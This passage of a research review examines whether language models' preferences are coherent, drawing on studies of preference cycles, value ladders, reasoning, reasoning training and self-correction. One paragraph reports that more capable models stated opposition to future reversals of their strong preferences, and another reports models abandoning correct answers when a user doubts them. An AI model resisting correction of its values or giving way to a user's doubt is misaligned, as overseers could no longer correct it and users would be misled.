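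To look for such mixtures, the researchers fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices and estimated how many the model effectively used. This number is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the choices and 2 if the model uses two equally often. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The researchers didn't compare the mixture with the *Utility Engineering* formula, and they note that their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that affects several options together.

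Two of the models were from Google's Gemma family:

| Task | Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Jokes | 1.00 | 3.12 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half-lives | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model, Gemma 4, had a more unified ranking on moral dilemmas and a less unified one on jokes. If scale generally made preferences more consistent, we would expect both rankings to become more unified. Gemma 4 is also from a newer generation, so size may have had little to do with either change. Its moral ranking puts saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals, much like the most common ranking among the humans whose answers the researchers analysed. Google may have trained it on more material that favours this ranking.

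A model can have a single consistent ranking without knowing much. OLMo 3, a small model with 7 billion weights, used a single ranking for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may settle on one uninformative order. Partial knowledge can make a model less consistent than no knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver as the third-largest of 50 American cities and sometimes as the 41st, although it is the 19th largest in the country. Learning the correct population would also remove this inconsistency. A model's consistency may first fall and then rise as it learns about a subject, so a comparison between two model sizes could show either a fall or a rise.

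Wasson and colleagues tested whether the model's choices in each of their 60 sets could come from any mixture of rankings, and only 13 sets passed. To see how a set can fail, suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. If every choice follows some ranking, at least 90% of the rankings it uses must put A above B and B above C, so it must choose A over C at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its choices. In the other 47 sets, the model's judgement seems to depend on which two principles it is comparing, or on where they appear in the question.

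### Choices between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on questions with a simpler structure. Each option was an investment with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For example, a model might choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

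When a model's first two choices among three investments implied a ranking, its third choice usually agreed with it. The lowest rate of agreement was 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and four of the twelve models scored 100%. This may be an easy test, because a model can stay consistent by applying one rule to each investment's return and risk, such as subtracting a penalty for risk from the return. A rule of this kind explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' preferences. There is no equally simple rule for comparing very different things, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

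The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant features. In one test, the researchers offered two identical investments, so the model should have chosen each label half the time. In another, they added a third investment worse than both, which should not have changed the odds between the original two. A score of 1 is perfect. On the second test, a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three.

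The researchers tested two pairs of models in which both came from the same generation of a family but had different sizes:

| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated equally | Unaffected by a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion weights | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |

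In both families, the larger model had slightly fewer cycles but scored lower on the other two tests. This may not mean that larger models become more coherent in one way and less coherent in others.

Part of the decline comes from how the tests work. The larger models also respond more strongly to differences between investments. An extra percentage point of return shifts the log-odds of a choice by 0.311 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.632 in the larger one. Anything else that influences the choice, including an irrelevant option, may therefore have a larger effect on the odds.

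We can roughly correct for this by estimating how much extra return would have changed the odds as much as the irrelevant option did. For Qwen, it is about 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. For Llama, it is about 4.1 in the smaller model and 3.0 in the larger. These exact figures are unreliable because the calculation treats each average score as though it came from a single question. But relative to how strongly returns affect their choices, the larger models don't seem clearly worse at ignoring the added option. They aren't clearly better either, which is still surprising if scale generally makes models more coherent.

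### Preferences that change with the setting

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored the same outcomes differently when the language, spelling, wording or labels of a question changed, or when the question came after long passages about software. The scores stayed highly correlated throughout.

According to *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values*, changing the setting in which a model is deployed shifts its preferences far more than rewording the question or swapping the options. The shifts occur mostly in subjective decisions, such as those about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, while choices with a more objective basis remain stable. Not every shift is an inconsistency, since a model might reasonably answer differently as a medical assistant than as a military one. But a preference ranking measured in one setting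 may not describe the model in another.

Consistency also depends on what the questions are about. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most lacked unified preferences. Low cycle rates on a broad list of events therefore don't guarantee coherence on the questions that would matter most if a model were deciding about its own future.

### Whether the preferences guide action

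In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as we expect people to. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people or animals. Scores fitted to the other choices predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' preferences were highly consistent by the standard of *Utility Engineering*.

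The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without being told the outcomes.

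Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models could write better, since entries written with an added message about the importance of doing well won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Widening the gap between the two outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

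This is strong evidence that the measured preferences don't work as incentives for these models on these tasks, but it doesn't show that they never affect behaviour. A professional translator might take the same care over every job and still have strong views about where the profits should go. A model might also doubt that any sponsor exists, although Zhou and Ackerman's other results suggest that the promised outcome can matter. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that they thought post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so the lower win rate may be a learned reaction to harmful requests and have little to do with the models' rankings.

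Zhou and Ackerman also describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effect on their task performance. So the rankings may predict what a model recommends better than they predict how well it performs tasks.

Even choices about outcomes can differ between a questionnaire and a more realistic situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict the results of their choices in games. It looked only at the final round, when models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions still differed from the actual results, most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself.

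These results bear on whether models repair their own inconsistencies, because a money pump works only on a system that acts on its preferences. If a model works no harder for outcomes it ranks high than for those it ranks low, a cycle among those outcomes would rarely cause it losses, and it would have little reason to remove the cycle. Yet capable models have few such cycles, so something other than pressure to avoid losses has probably made them rare.

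### Why scale may not be the cause

Mazeika and colleagues describe their results in terms of scale, but they plot preference cycles against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their chart therefore shows that models that know more have fewer cycles. A model might know more because it has more weights, or because its developers trained it on more or better text.

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in post-training as well as size. Suppose a company spends five times as much on human feedback for its flagship model as for its smallest one. The feedback could make the flagship more consistent, but on a chart of cycle rate against model size, the improvement would look like an effect of size. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models for most of their experiments, so their comparisons don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

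The correlation fits all of the main explanations:

- Larger models might be better at noticing conflicts among their preferences, and resolve them.
- They might know more about what people generally value. Most people would rather receive $500,000 than $10, so many of these questions have something close to a correct answer, and learning the answers would produce consistency as a by-product.
- Their developers might have trained them harder on human comparisons, or used reward models that can only represent a single ranking.

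Some details of *Utility Engineering* fit the last two explanations better. The models answered with a single letter, so they couldn't write down their preferences and look for conflicts. Any self-repair would have had to happen during training or within the computation that produced the letter. Different models' rankings also became more alike as capability increased. If each model had resolved its own contradictions, they would have had no obvious reason to reach the same ranking, since a cycle of preferences can be broken in several ways. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converged because they learned from overlapping text. But models that began with very similar preferences could also have repaired them in similar ways, so the convergence doesn't rule out self-repair.

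One result from Mazeika and colleagues seems more directly relevant to self-repair. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two options would be reversed in the future, and more capable models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. An agent like this might still accept small corrections that protect what it values most. But the models only stated a preference about changing, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

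Training can change a model's preferences even when its size stays fixed. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used further training to give the same model a chosen attitude to risk. Changing what a model prefers, however, is different from making its preferences more consistent. After the assembly training, the model named its highest-scoring option in open questions 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

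More recent small models also weaken the link between size and consistency. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the fitted scores predicted 93.6% of the held-out choices of Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and 93.4% of those of DeepSeek V3.2, which is many times larger. The outcomes the models chose between were mostly numbers of lives saved, so the ranking may have been easy to learn.

A small model could become as consistent as a larger one through distillation, in which a developer trains the small model to imitate the larger one's outputs. If the larger model has a consistent preference ranking, the small model may learn to reproduce it without acquiring whatever ability made the larger model consistent. The small model would then look equally coherent without having repaired its own inconsistencies, even if the larger model had repaired its own.

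## Whether reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, models usually had to answer with a single letter. Many recent models can write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Comparing a model's choices with reasoning on and off shows what reasoning does while the weights stay fixed. The effect of reasoning training is a separate question, because training changes the weights and could affect a model's choices even when it answers immediately.

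Switching reasoning on usually makes a model's choices more consistent, but the effect ranges from a very large gain to a moderate loss. There is less evidence on reasoning training, and it is harder to interpret.

### Happiness or an alligator

The most detailed test, in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), checks whether improving an option ever makes a model choose it less often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, such as a person being happy for ten minutes, and built a seven-rung "value ladder" around each. On the lowest rung of the happiness ladder, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment. The original outcome is the fourth rung, and on the seventh the person is happier than ever before.

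The model compares each rung with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator's life. A coherent model might prefer the alligator to every rung, or prefer happiness from some rung upwards, but it shouldn't switch back to the alligator as the happiness gets stronger. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, choosing happiness less often on the fourth rung than on the third, and less often on the seventh than on the sixth. If such a fall changes the model's majority choice, its preferences form a cycle. It prefers the weaker happiness to the alligator, the alligator to the stronger happiness, and, when asked directly, the stronger happiness to the weaker.

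Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked 146 of them. Ajayi and colleagues kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 put all seven rungs in the intended order, chose the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons, and didn't find strong evidence that the rungs differed in some other way. This left 100 ladders. Each model compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order, making about 420,000 choices.

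The 20 trials for each pair give a choice rate, and the rates for the seven rungs form a curve. The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall from one rung to the next. Across 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning either on or off, the average was 59.5%. Six models took the test both ways:

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Curves with a clear upward trend, off | Curves with a clear upward trend, on |
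|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made a large difference to all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. A curve fails if it has even one fall, so these scores can make the models look more erratic than they are. If each of the six steps on a ladder had an independent 20% chance of a fall, about 26% of curves would pass. With a 9% chance, about 57% would. So Nano's improvement is roughly what we would see if reasoning halved its rate of falls.

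Size had no consistent effect. Mini scored higher than both Nano and the full-sized GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. This doesn't fit the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale. Two much smaller models without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distilling a small model from a larger one may make its values more coherent, but they didn't test this.

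Outside the GPT-5.4 family, the gains were small or absent. Opus 4.6 improved by 4.1 percentage points and Nemotron by 2.1, while GLM-4.5 got worse by 8.8. In direct comparisons between rungs of the same ladder, the three GPT-5.4 models chose the better rung slightly more often with reasoning on, and the other three chose it slightly less often.

Some of this may come from the experimental setup. The model was told to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off and to take its time when reasoning was on, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as in reasoning. When reasoning, the GPT-5.4 models were also limited to 150 to 200 output tokens, compared with 3,000 for the others. If this limit cut off some responses before the answer, the analysis would have left them out, and the remaining questions may have been the easier ones.

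### Steady choices and insensitive ones

A flat curve passes the test because it never falls. A model that ignores the quality of the happiness and always saves the alligator has a rate of 0% on all seven rungs, so its curve passes. If another model also ignores the quality but picks at random each time, its rates will rise and fall, and well under 1% of its curves will pass. The two models get very different scores, although neither is sensitive to what the ladder varies. Even a model that always answered "A" would score 100%, since averaging the two orders would give it a rate of 50% on every rung.

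Reasoning could therefore raise a model's score just by making it more decisive. The last two columns of the table give some support to this. They show how often a statistical test found an upward trend, meaning that the model chose the ladder option more often as that option improved. Upward trends were less common for all six models when they reasoned. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but the fewest curves with an upward trend, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat.

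A flat curve can be reasonable. Someone who would rather save a species from extinction than give anyone ten minutes of happiness has no reason to change their mind when the happiness becomes more intense. Flatness can't explain all the results, because GLM-4.5 had fewer upward trends with reasoning and still scored lower. The rungs do affect the models' choices, since knowing the rung helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back in about 95% of cases. But the scores alone don't show how much of GPT-5.4's improvement came from removing contradictions and how much from giving the same answer all the way up the ladder.

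The test also makes no allowance for small changes, because it requires strict monotonicity. A curve fails if the model chooses happiness 11 times out of 20 on one rung and 10 times on the next. Wasson and colleagues point out that variation between attempts isn't irrational in itself. A fair test therefore needs a standard for how much variation to allow.

Some falls may not be contradictions, because a model might rank the rungs differently from the intended order. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models chose the intended rung in 97.3% of direct comparisons. But only 6 of the 21 pairs on a ladder are neighbours, and the rest should be easier. If all the disagreements were between neighbours, the models would have disagreed with the intended order on about 9% of neighbouring pairs. A fall rate of about 8% per step is enough to produce the average score of 59.5%. This is an extreme case,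 but disagreement about the order could explain a substantial share of the failures. Scoring each model against its own ranking would remove the problem.

### A model before post-training

GLM-4.5 Base, which was pretrained but not post-trained, scored 10.1%. The post-trained hybrid version scored 79.5% without reasoning. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* present this as strong support for the view that a pretrained model is a mixture of many possible characters and post-training selects from them.

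The two scores aren't comparable, however. The hybrid model wrote its answers, while the researchers calculated the base model's choices from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Rates calculated from probabilities may differ slightly on every rung, so a curve that would have been flat in written answers can fail because of a tiny dip. In the experiment on statements and their negations, Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities also looked less coherent when the researchers took them from its internal scores.

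The base model's other results suggest that its preferences were far from random. If the seven rates were all different and in random order, only 1 curve in 5,040 would pass, so 10.1% is much better than chance. The trend test also found an upward trend in 87.4% of its curves, a higher share than for nearly every other configuration. Curves that generally rise but contain small dips would fit all these figures better than the explanation in an appendix to the study, that the base model's preferences ran in the wrong direction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with so many upward trends. Post-training may well make models more consistent, but this comparison can't show by how much.

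### Whether reasoning reveals values or creates them

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones, because it helped most on subjects where models were already fairly consistent. GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. They argue that if reasoning built coherence where there was none, it should have helped most where the models were least coherent.

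The contrast depends on very few ladders, four about life and species and one about religion. A single ladder gives 30 curves, so GPT-5.4's gain on religion is only one extra curve. All 30 curves share the same seven statements, so one badly written or debatable statement could spoil most of them. GPT-5.4 Mini provides a somewhat better comparison. Reasoning raised its score from 58% to 86% on seven ladders about global politics, and from 29% to 36% on three about personal freedom.

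Even with more ladders, the inference would be doubtful. Comparing models instead of subjects gives the opposite pattern, since GPT-5.4 Nano had the lowest initial score and gained the most from reasoning. By the same argument, this would show that reasoning does create coherence. Reasoning could also create coherence and still work best on easier cases. Someone learning to juggle may improve quickly with three balls and hardly at all with seven, but this doesn't show that they already knew how to juggle three.

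Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that models are less consistent about religion and personal freedom because the people who wrote the training text disagree about these topics. Chawla and colleagues give a similar explanation for preference cycles. If it's right, reasoning might do little to make a model consistent across separate conversations, because the model could argue from a different outlook in each one.

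### Tests of rational choice

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four conditions for expected-utility choice that Bales examined.

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped. A model failed if it changed its choice or declined to compare them.
- For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent when this leads to a death.
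- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch to the gamble at one point and not switch back.
- For independence, they checked whether a preference survived when they mixed both options with the same chance of a third outcome.

Models with reasoning satisfied these conditions more often than models without it, across several families and sizes. This agrees with the results for GPT-5.4 and doesn't depend on value ladders.

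But many of the questions had a correct answer that a model could calculate. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to make as much money as possible. If the chance of $30 is *p*, the gamble pays 10 + 20*p* dollars on average, which is more than $20 when *p* is above one half. A model that calculates this correctly each time will switch exactly once, so its consistency is a by-product of being correct.

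Reasoning models often used the same rule without being told to. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched from a guaranteed payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the payment. A simple rule may also have kept models consistent when they chose between investments, and writing out the calculation probably makes such a rule easier to follow.

Reasoning did not remove every fault. Qwen3-4B stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, and other reasoning models tended to do the same. A trader could use such prices as a money pump. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have led models to offer generous prices.

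The rule a model follows can also change with its instructions. Qwen3-4B refused nearly every gamble when prompted to act afraid, and when prompted to act angry, it gambled even if the average payout was lower than the guaranteed payment. Its written reasoning typically took the emotion as a premise and worked out what a frightened or angry person would do. Yet emotional prompts lowered its scores on the four conditions only modestly. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a standard consistently within one setting, but doesn't ensure that it will apply the same standard in another.

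### When reasoning makes the order matter more

Asking a model to explain itself can also make its choices less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured how strongly an option's position influenced four small models choosing between investments. A score of zero means position had no effect, and a change of sign means the model favoured the other position.

| Model | Position bias when answering directly | Position bias when explaining first |
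|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The models generally became more decisive when they explained their choices, which alone would make any bias look larger on this scale. But greater decisiveness can't explain why Qwen 3 8B began to favour the opposite position. One possibility is that a model starts by discussing whichever option stands out and then finds reasons for choosing it, so that it justifies the bias instead of correcting it.

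These were small models, and the researchers asked them to explain their choices within an ordinary answer. Larger models with extensive reasoning training may behave differently. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, for example, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of the models. The evidence therefore supports a general tendency for reasoning to make capable models' choices more consistent, with clear exceptions.

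### What reasoning training does to the weights

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to test the same model just before and just after it, with written reasoning both on and off. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to the before-and-after comparison. The researchers gave models 100 competition mathematics problems, each in three wordings, and let them try each wording 16 times. They counted a problem as consistently solved if a model solved each wording at least once.

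For each family, they compared a pretrained model, a version they had trained to imitate written solutions, and the developer's released version. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, with 48 attempts at the original wording. It shows how often a model gave its most common answer, correct or not.

| Model | Version | All three wordings solved | At least one wording solved | Share of the most common answer |
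|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Pretrained | 26% | 53% | 19.6% |
| | Imitation | 58% | 75% | 36.7% |
| | Released | 84% | 89% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained | 33% | 55% | 19.4% |
| | Imitation | 65% | 81% | 48.4% |
| | Released | 87% | 90% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Pretrained | 5% | 22% | 7.4% |
| | Imitation | 21% | 46% | 11.4% |
| | Released | 20% | 45% | 10.5% |

The Qwen3 models became much more consistent after pretraining. The pretrained Qwen3-4B failed at least one wording of about half the problems it could solve, compared with 6% for the released version. But Qwen used distillation for these models' final training, rather than rewards for correct answers. In the last stage, the small model wrote its own solutions while a larger model's predictions guided its training on each word. The larger models had been through reinforcement learning, so the small ones may have inherited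 some of its effects.

Of the three models, only DeepSeekMath had a released version with reasoning training in the usual sense, and that version was no more consistent than the one trained by imitation. The two differed by 1 percentage point, which is one problem. The released version gave fewer different answers to each problem, about 10 on average instead of 29, but it didn't give its most common answer any more often.

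Reinforcement learning may still have had an effect. The table doesn't include the model's score before that training, because DeepSeek started from its own imitation-trained model, not the one Li and colleagues made. Results from a small model that can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time may also not generalize to much larger ones that write long chains of reasoning.

The main measure is also closer to accuracy than to consistency. A model that gives 16 different answers to each wording can pass as long as one of them is correct, while a model that gives the same wrong answer every time fails. The share of the most common answer is a better measure of consistency because it doesn't depend on correctness. For Qwen3, it rose from about 20% to 70%. The models also became much more accurate over the same stages, so the added consistency looks like a by-product of accuracy.

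Rewarding correct answers may also make a model's reasoning more definite. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning on medical calculations. They removed any stated answers from each model's chains of reasoning and gave the chains to five other models to finish. The training raised the rate at which the five models agreed with one another from 11% to 39% for chains from the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, and from 25% to 46% for chains from Llama-3.2-3B.

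The readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44% for Llama's chains but stayed at about 30% for the smaller model's. So training can produce reasoning that leads its readers to the same conclusion without leading them to the right one. This agreement is between different models given the same text, which is different from one model giving the same answer across conversations. More definite reasoning should make a model's answers match more often if it writes similar reasoning in two conversations, but could lead it more reliably to two different answers if it starts from different considerations each time.

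There are also hints that reasoning training can make models worse at meeting other requirements. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models became worse at answering in the requested language as problems got harder, while models without reasoning stayed comparatively stable. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages, even when it was free to reason in any language. However, answering in the wrong language is more a failure to follow instructions than a contradiction, and the models compared may differ in more than their reasoning training.

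### Whether any model noticed a contradiction

In the ladder experiment, each request contained one rung and one alternative. When GPT-5.4 Nano compared an alligator with intense happiness, it had no access to its choice when the happiness was mild. Tak and colleagues also asked for each comparison separately. So reasoning can't have helped these models by letting them detect conflicts between their answers. It's more likely that writing out their reasons led them to consider the same things each time, or to use the same rule.

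A model could still find a conflict by imagining the other questions. Before choosing the alligator, it might check whether it would choose differently if the person were a little less happy. The scores don't show whether this happened, but Ajayi and colleagues recorded what the models wrote in the reasoning condition, so someone could search those responses for such checks.

The mathematical training isn't evidence that the model notices its inconsistencies either, since distillation and rewards for correct answers can both make its answers agree without the model comparing them.

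Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it would prefer to receive $20 or $30, or was indifferent. In its reasoning, the model alternated between choosing the larger sum and pointing out that an AI can't receive money. It concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", then answered "B", the $30. This is a single response from a small model, but the model didn't correct either the conclusion or the answer, even though they were only a few words apart.

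## Whether models can find and correct their own mistakes

In the tests of reasoning, the models never saw their earlier answers, so they couldn't compare them. Other researchers ask a model to review an answer it has just given. This should be an easy case for the view that capable agents repair themselves, because the old answer is in the context and there is usually a correct answer that the model might reach on a second look.

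In 2023, models that reviewed their own answers usually made them worse. Some newer models improve their answers this way, but others still make them worse. Training can improve the results, though much of the improvement may come from models changing fewer right answers rather than fixing more wrong ones.

### Three experiments from 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model gets no outside feedback. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options often looked relevant, so the request to look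 for problems may have led the model to switch to one of them.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Under this rule a model never revises a right answer, so even random guessing would improve its score. Other gains came from first prompts that explained the task poorly. In one writing task, self-correction seemed to help until the researchers explained the task fully in the first prompt. The first attempts then scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

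A model has to find a mistake before it can deliberately fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on where the first mistake was.

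The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistake. In puzzles about keeping track of shuffled objects, it fixed 43.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. This was correction only in a loose sense, because software deleted the faulty step and everything after it, then had the model write new versions of the step until one differed from the original. Restarting from a randomly chosen step also fixed 20.4% of the wrong answers, so some of the benefit came from trying again.

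Users can also prompt a model to review its answer by expressing doubt. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models after they had answered classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because most of its first answers were right and some of the wrong ones changed to other wrong answers.

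The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Asking whether the model was absolutely certain lowered scores by 7.2 points on average, while adding "I don't think so" to "are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. This shows that a model may withdraw an answer to agree with someone, without having found an error in it. It isn't a pure test of intrinsic self-correction, though, because a user's disagreement is a kind of evidence.

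### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it fixes 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 4 right answers and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 76%, even though it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

In general, if *a* is the initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, the new accuracy is

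*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*.

Revision helps when (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *as*, which is the same as

*a* < *f* / (*f* + *s*).

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. A model that started at 50% accuracy with the same two rates would improve to 55%.

The requirement becomes much stricter as accuracy rises. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, to break even, a model with 75% accuracy must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model with 95% accuracy must do so at nineteen times the rate. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 therefore doesn't show that it was bad at fixing mistakes. It may have spoiled 8 right answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 of its mistakes, and the published totals don't show which.

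More reviews don't solve the problem. If the two rates stay the same in every round, the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) implies that accuracy approaches the break-even value regardless of where it starts. The model that started at 80% would fall to 76%, then about 73%, then 71%, and eventually settle near 67%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates in newer models. The table shows three of these models, with break-even values calculated from the formula. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

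| Model and test | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many right answers that it introduced more errors than it corrected.

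Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Self-correction therefore no longer generally fails, at least on the last two tests. But some of the gains may again reflect poor first attempts. Llama-3.1-8B initially scored only 17.4% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, while the older Llama-2-70B scored 62.0% in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The procedures also differed between models, and one was so conservative that OLMo-3-7B neither fixed nor spoiled any answers.

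A model would do better if it could tell which answers were worth reviewing. Zhang trained small classifiers to select these answers using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing only the selected answers raised it from 80.8% to 86.0%. Zhang treats this result as exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were kept separate from those used to tune the classifier.

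Better models may also have less to gain from revision because their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its mistakes, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. At that rate, revision would lower the DeepSeek model's accuracy if it turned more than about 1% of its right answers into wrong ones. The comparison covers only three models, and the strongest made few mistakes to measure.

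### Fixing a mistake without finding it

The Claude model in that study detected only 10.1% of its mistakes but fixed 29.1%, so it must have fixed many without identifying them, probably by solving the problem again. When the researchers gave the model its own guess about where the mistake was, it fixed only 12.8%. A wrong guess may have directed it to a correct part of the solution.

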